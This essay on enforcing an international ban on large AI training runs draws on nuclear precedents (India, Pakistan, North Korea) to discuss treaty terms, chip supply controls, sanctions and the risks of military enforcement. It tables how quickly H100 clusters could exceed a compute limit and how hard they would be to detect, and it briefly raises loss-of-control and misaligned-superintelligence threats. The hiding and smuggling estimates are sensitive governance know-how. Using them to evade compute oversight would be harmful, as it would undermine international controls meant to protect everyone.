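Under the MIRI draft, an attack on a state's AI projects must end once members verify that the forbidden work has stopped, or once the state gives up the relevant chips. The state would still have the model. It could promise to delete every copy, but nobody could verify that it had. The terms for its return would therefore have to govern its future conduct by banning further runs, placing inspectors in its data centres, and forbidding it to publish or sell the weights. The state could still publish or sell them within hours, and members could never reverse the damage.

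The penalty for defecting also affects states that have not yet defected. Manheim (2026) argues in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* that any treaty will be vulnerable because the possible gain from defecting is so large. He proposes that governments publicly agree to punish a defector by more than it gains. He also hopes that a future superintelligence would take the agreement as guidance on how to treat a defector that built it, which is a lot to expect of a system that might not share its makers' values.

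Manheim's principle addresses a weakness in the Indian precedent, since India ended up with both its bombs and nuclear trade. But governments could hardly measure what a powerful model was worth, and a state that expected ruinous punishment whatever it did next would have no reason to stop at one run. Miller's work on sanctions also suggests that threats work only if restraint brings relief. The two ideas are compatible if a state that returns gets worse terms than it would have had by joining at the start. It could face closer inspection than other members and wait several years to buy new chips. Those terms would give it a reason to come back without giving undecided states a reason to defect first.

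### Cutting off chips first or imposing sanctions afterwards

Nuclear suppliers tightened their rules only after India's 1974 explosion, and the new rules were still too loose to stop Pakistan. Sanctions imposed after a test never made a state give up its weapons. Governments enforcing a ban on training runs would have even more reason to act early, because a large cluster could finish a forbidden run before diplomats could meet.

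Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, on realistic but optimistic assumptions. The times for larger clusters are scaled from that figure, assuming the developer can use all the chips equally well. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' view of how hard each cluster would be to find.

| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Difficulty of finding them |
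|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | Possibly quite hard |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |

Those judgements assume that local authorities help find the smaller sites. Foreign intelligence agencies could probably find a site with about 10,000 H100s on their own, but for anything smaller the draft relies on sales records, interviews and domestic police. A non-member state would provide none of these, so it could plausibly hide 1,000 chips and use them to exceed the limit in under two weeks.

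A ban therefore has to start cutting off the supply of chips before a state acquires even a modest cluster. The MIRI draft would monitor chip factories, track each new chip to its destination, and give members 120 days to list and consolidate their existing clusters. Hendrycks and colleagues would add chips that report their location and shut down if moved to the wrong country. They admit these features would reduce smuggling but not end it.

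Unlike later sanctions, denying chips early harms every state outside the agreement, including those that never planned a large run. A hospital system in a non-member country might lose its chips because of what its government could do with them. Monitored rental reduces this harm, and members should probably keep it available to any state that has not defected.

### A large friendly economy

Suppose a democracy with a big market and close ties to the United States refuses to join the ban because the limit would keep its companies behind American ones. It already owns 20,000 H100s and uses them to train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which takes about three days. It then announces the result.

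India is the closest precedent, and it suggests that many governments would criticise a newcomer's training run, the United States would impose penalties, and American exporters would soon ask for exemptions. After some years the United States would want the newcomer's help with something else, and the two would negotiate. The newcomer would keep its model and promise not to train a bigger one, and in return it would regain full access to chips. Members that had accepted the limit from the beginning would resent the deal.

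This prediction is weak on timing. India's bargain took ten years, and for most of that time its existing weapons met its needs. An AI model can be out of date within months, so the newcomer would want to train again long before anybody offered it terms. Its companies would also earn money from each new model, whereas nobody made money from an Indian test. A bargain would have to come quickly and include something to replace the lost runs, such as access to members' best permitted models.

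Size could also make a state easier to deter. A large economy that sells to the whole world has more to lose from sanctions than an isolated one, and Miller found that these are the states that the threat of sanctions deters. The threat would have to be credible, though, and a close ally would have good reason to doubt that the United States would carry it out.

### A state answering its rival's run

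Suppose two hostile neighbours both stay out of the ban. One announces a forbidden run and hints that its new model is good at cyberattacks. The other has 1,000 H100s and a team that knows how to use them.

Pakistan tested 17 days after India, although it was close to a financial crisis and expected sanctions. On that precedent, a second state would start training within weeks of its neighbour, and it could reach 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. It would justify the run as necessary rather than claim a general right to train, and it would probably stop if its neighbour did. The best time to prevent the second run would be immediately after the first, when other states could visibly punish the first state and offer the second some protection. In 1998 Britain, France and Russia declined to punish India while Pakistan was still deciding whether to test.

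Protection might be easier to provide in AI than it was for Pakistan, which wanted to show that it could do what India had done. No outsider could do that for it. But members of a ban could help a state worried about cyberattacks by securing its networks or letting it use a strong defensive model under supervision. They would need to have the offer ready in advance, since nobody will design such a programme in 12 days.

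The analogy between nuclear tests and AI training runs is weakest after two neighbouring states have both finished theirs. Once Pakistan had tested, neither it nor India gained much from testing again, and a rough balance held. But a slightly better model might give one neighbour a temporary advantage, so each could have reason to keep training. The second state could also catch up without breaking the limit on training if the first published its model's weights.

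### An isolated state that accepts lasting punishment

The third newcomer has little trade to lose and a leadership that believes a powerful model will keep it in power. North Korea was in a similar position with nuclear weapons. It tested six times under increasingly heavy sanctions and then stopped, probably because it had learned enough. If this state behaved the same way, sanctions would make it poorer without stopping it. Enforcement would also weaken once the great powers quarrelled over something else.

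A newcomer's dependence on foreign chips is the best reason to expect a different outcome. North Korea could make its own plutonium, but an isolated state almost certainly couldn't make its own advanced AI chips. Members might therefore block its first run, which nobody managed to do with North Korea's first nuclear test. Money would not be the obstacle. UN experts suspected North Korea of stealing $3 billion online, which would buy roughly 96,000 H100s at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16. North Korea would have to buy them through smugglers, at higher prices and over a longer time, but 1% of that number would be enough to exceed the limit in under two weeks.

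A newcomer state could also avoid most of the training by starting from somebody else's model. More than 50 models trained with over 10²⁴ FLOP already existed in mid-2025, and many had public weights, so the MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of older models. That limit would not bind a non-member, which could do 10²³ FLOP of further training on 1,000 H100s in little more than a day.

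A newcomer's motives are harder to predict. Nuclear weapons benefit the state that holds them, but Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that a misaligned superintelligence would destroy its builder too. Leaders who believed this would have no reason to build one. But they might not believe it, or they could want a model far short of superintelligence to steal money or attack power grids.

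### If a single run could do irreversible harm

The nuclear norm has survived violations, but some supporters of an AI ban would reply that survival is worthless if the first serious violation kills everybody. Scher and colleagues make this argument when they compare their draft agreement with the NPT. They credit the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states but note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea got the bomb anyway, and they argue that even one superintelligence built outside their agreement would be as dangerous as a full-scale nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that people may have only one chance to get control right.

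If the MIRI authors are right about superintelligence, members cannot tolerate a run that could produce it. But a run above the limit is not necessarily intolerable, because the authors deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expected danger, to leave a margin for error and for better algorithms. Members could therefore treat a run slightly above the limit as a serious breach that they can absorb, and reserve emergency measures for much larger runs. The draft gives up part of this advantage by presuming that every unauthorised run above the limit aims at superintelligence.

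A graded response works only while the legal limit on training runs is well below the level at which they become dangerous. If that level were about 10²⁶ operations, a limit of 10²⁴ would leave a hundredfold margin, which efficiency gains of sixfold a year would use up in about two and a half years. MIRI proposes also banning research into more efficient training. That might slow the gains, since most of the leading researchers work in countries that would presumably join the ban, but newcomers could continue the research.

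Nobody knows at what level of capability AI models become dangerous, and this matters more than anything in the nuclear record when choosing between preventing every violation and tolerating some. Someone who thinks the danger begins just above today's best models should favor doing almost anything to prevent violations, while someone who thinks it begins far beyond them has more reason to accept some violations and concentrate on keeping other states from following.

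### If strict enforcement causes the harm

No government attacked India, Pakistan or North Korea over their tests. The precedents for force that Scher and colleagues cite were efforts to stop states from acquiring weapons: the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons when it was attacked, but a newcomer to AI training might, and bombing its data centres could start a nuclear war over a harmless model.

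The draft tries to contain the risk by requiring an attacker to state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, to limit civilian harm, and not to use the attack to take territory or change a government. Members would agree not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but a non-member would not have made that agreement and could regard the attack as an act of war.

If 10,000 chips can exceed the limit in 28 hours, an attacker that waited for evidence of a forbidden run would usually be too late. It would have to strike because the newcomer owned the chips, without knowing whether they were training a model or serving customers. For every state outside the agreement, a ban on training runs would then become a ban on owning that many chips. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections would help rivals distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services, but inspections need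 the newcomer's consent. They also prefer covert cyberattacks to bombs, though a state that discovers sabotage may retaliate.

Strict enforcement could also lock in the lead of the states that run it. The United States and China would each have a veto on the Council, and together they could amend the treaty for every member. Other governments could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore them. The training limit would apply equally to everyone, which is fairer than the NPT, but the leaders would keep the models they had already trained and most of the chips to run them. A newcomer could object to this much as India objected to the CTBT in 1996.

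Scher and colleagues answer that power would be even more concentrated without a ban, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. That is a good reply to somebody who expects superintelligence soon, but it will not persuade a government that wants a better medical model and sees two rivals deciding whether it may have one. The Council could reduce the grievance by adding members, and the leaders could do so by sharing their existing models, though a larger Council that still needed consensus would find it harder to act against anybody.

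It is also unclear whether a club of chip suppliers is the best starting point. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared a non-proliferation regime, a verification-based regime and an international monopoly on advanced AI, and concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible. When Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) republished their proposed agreement in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will for it did not exist.
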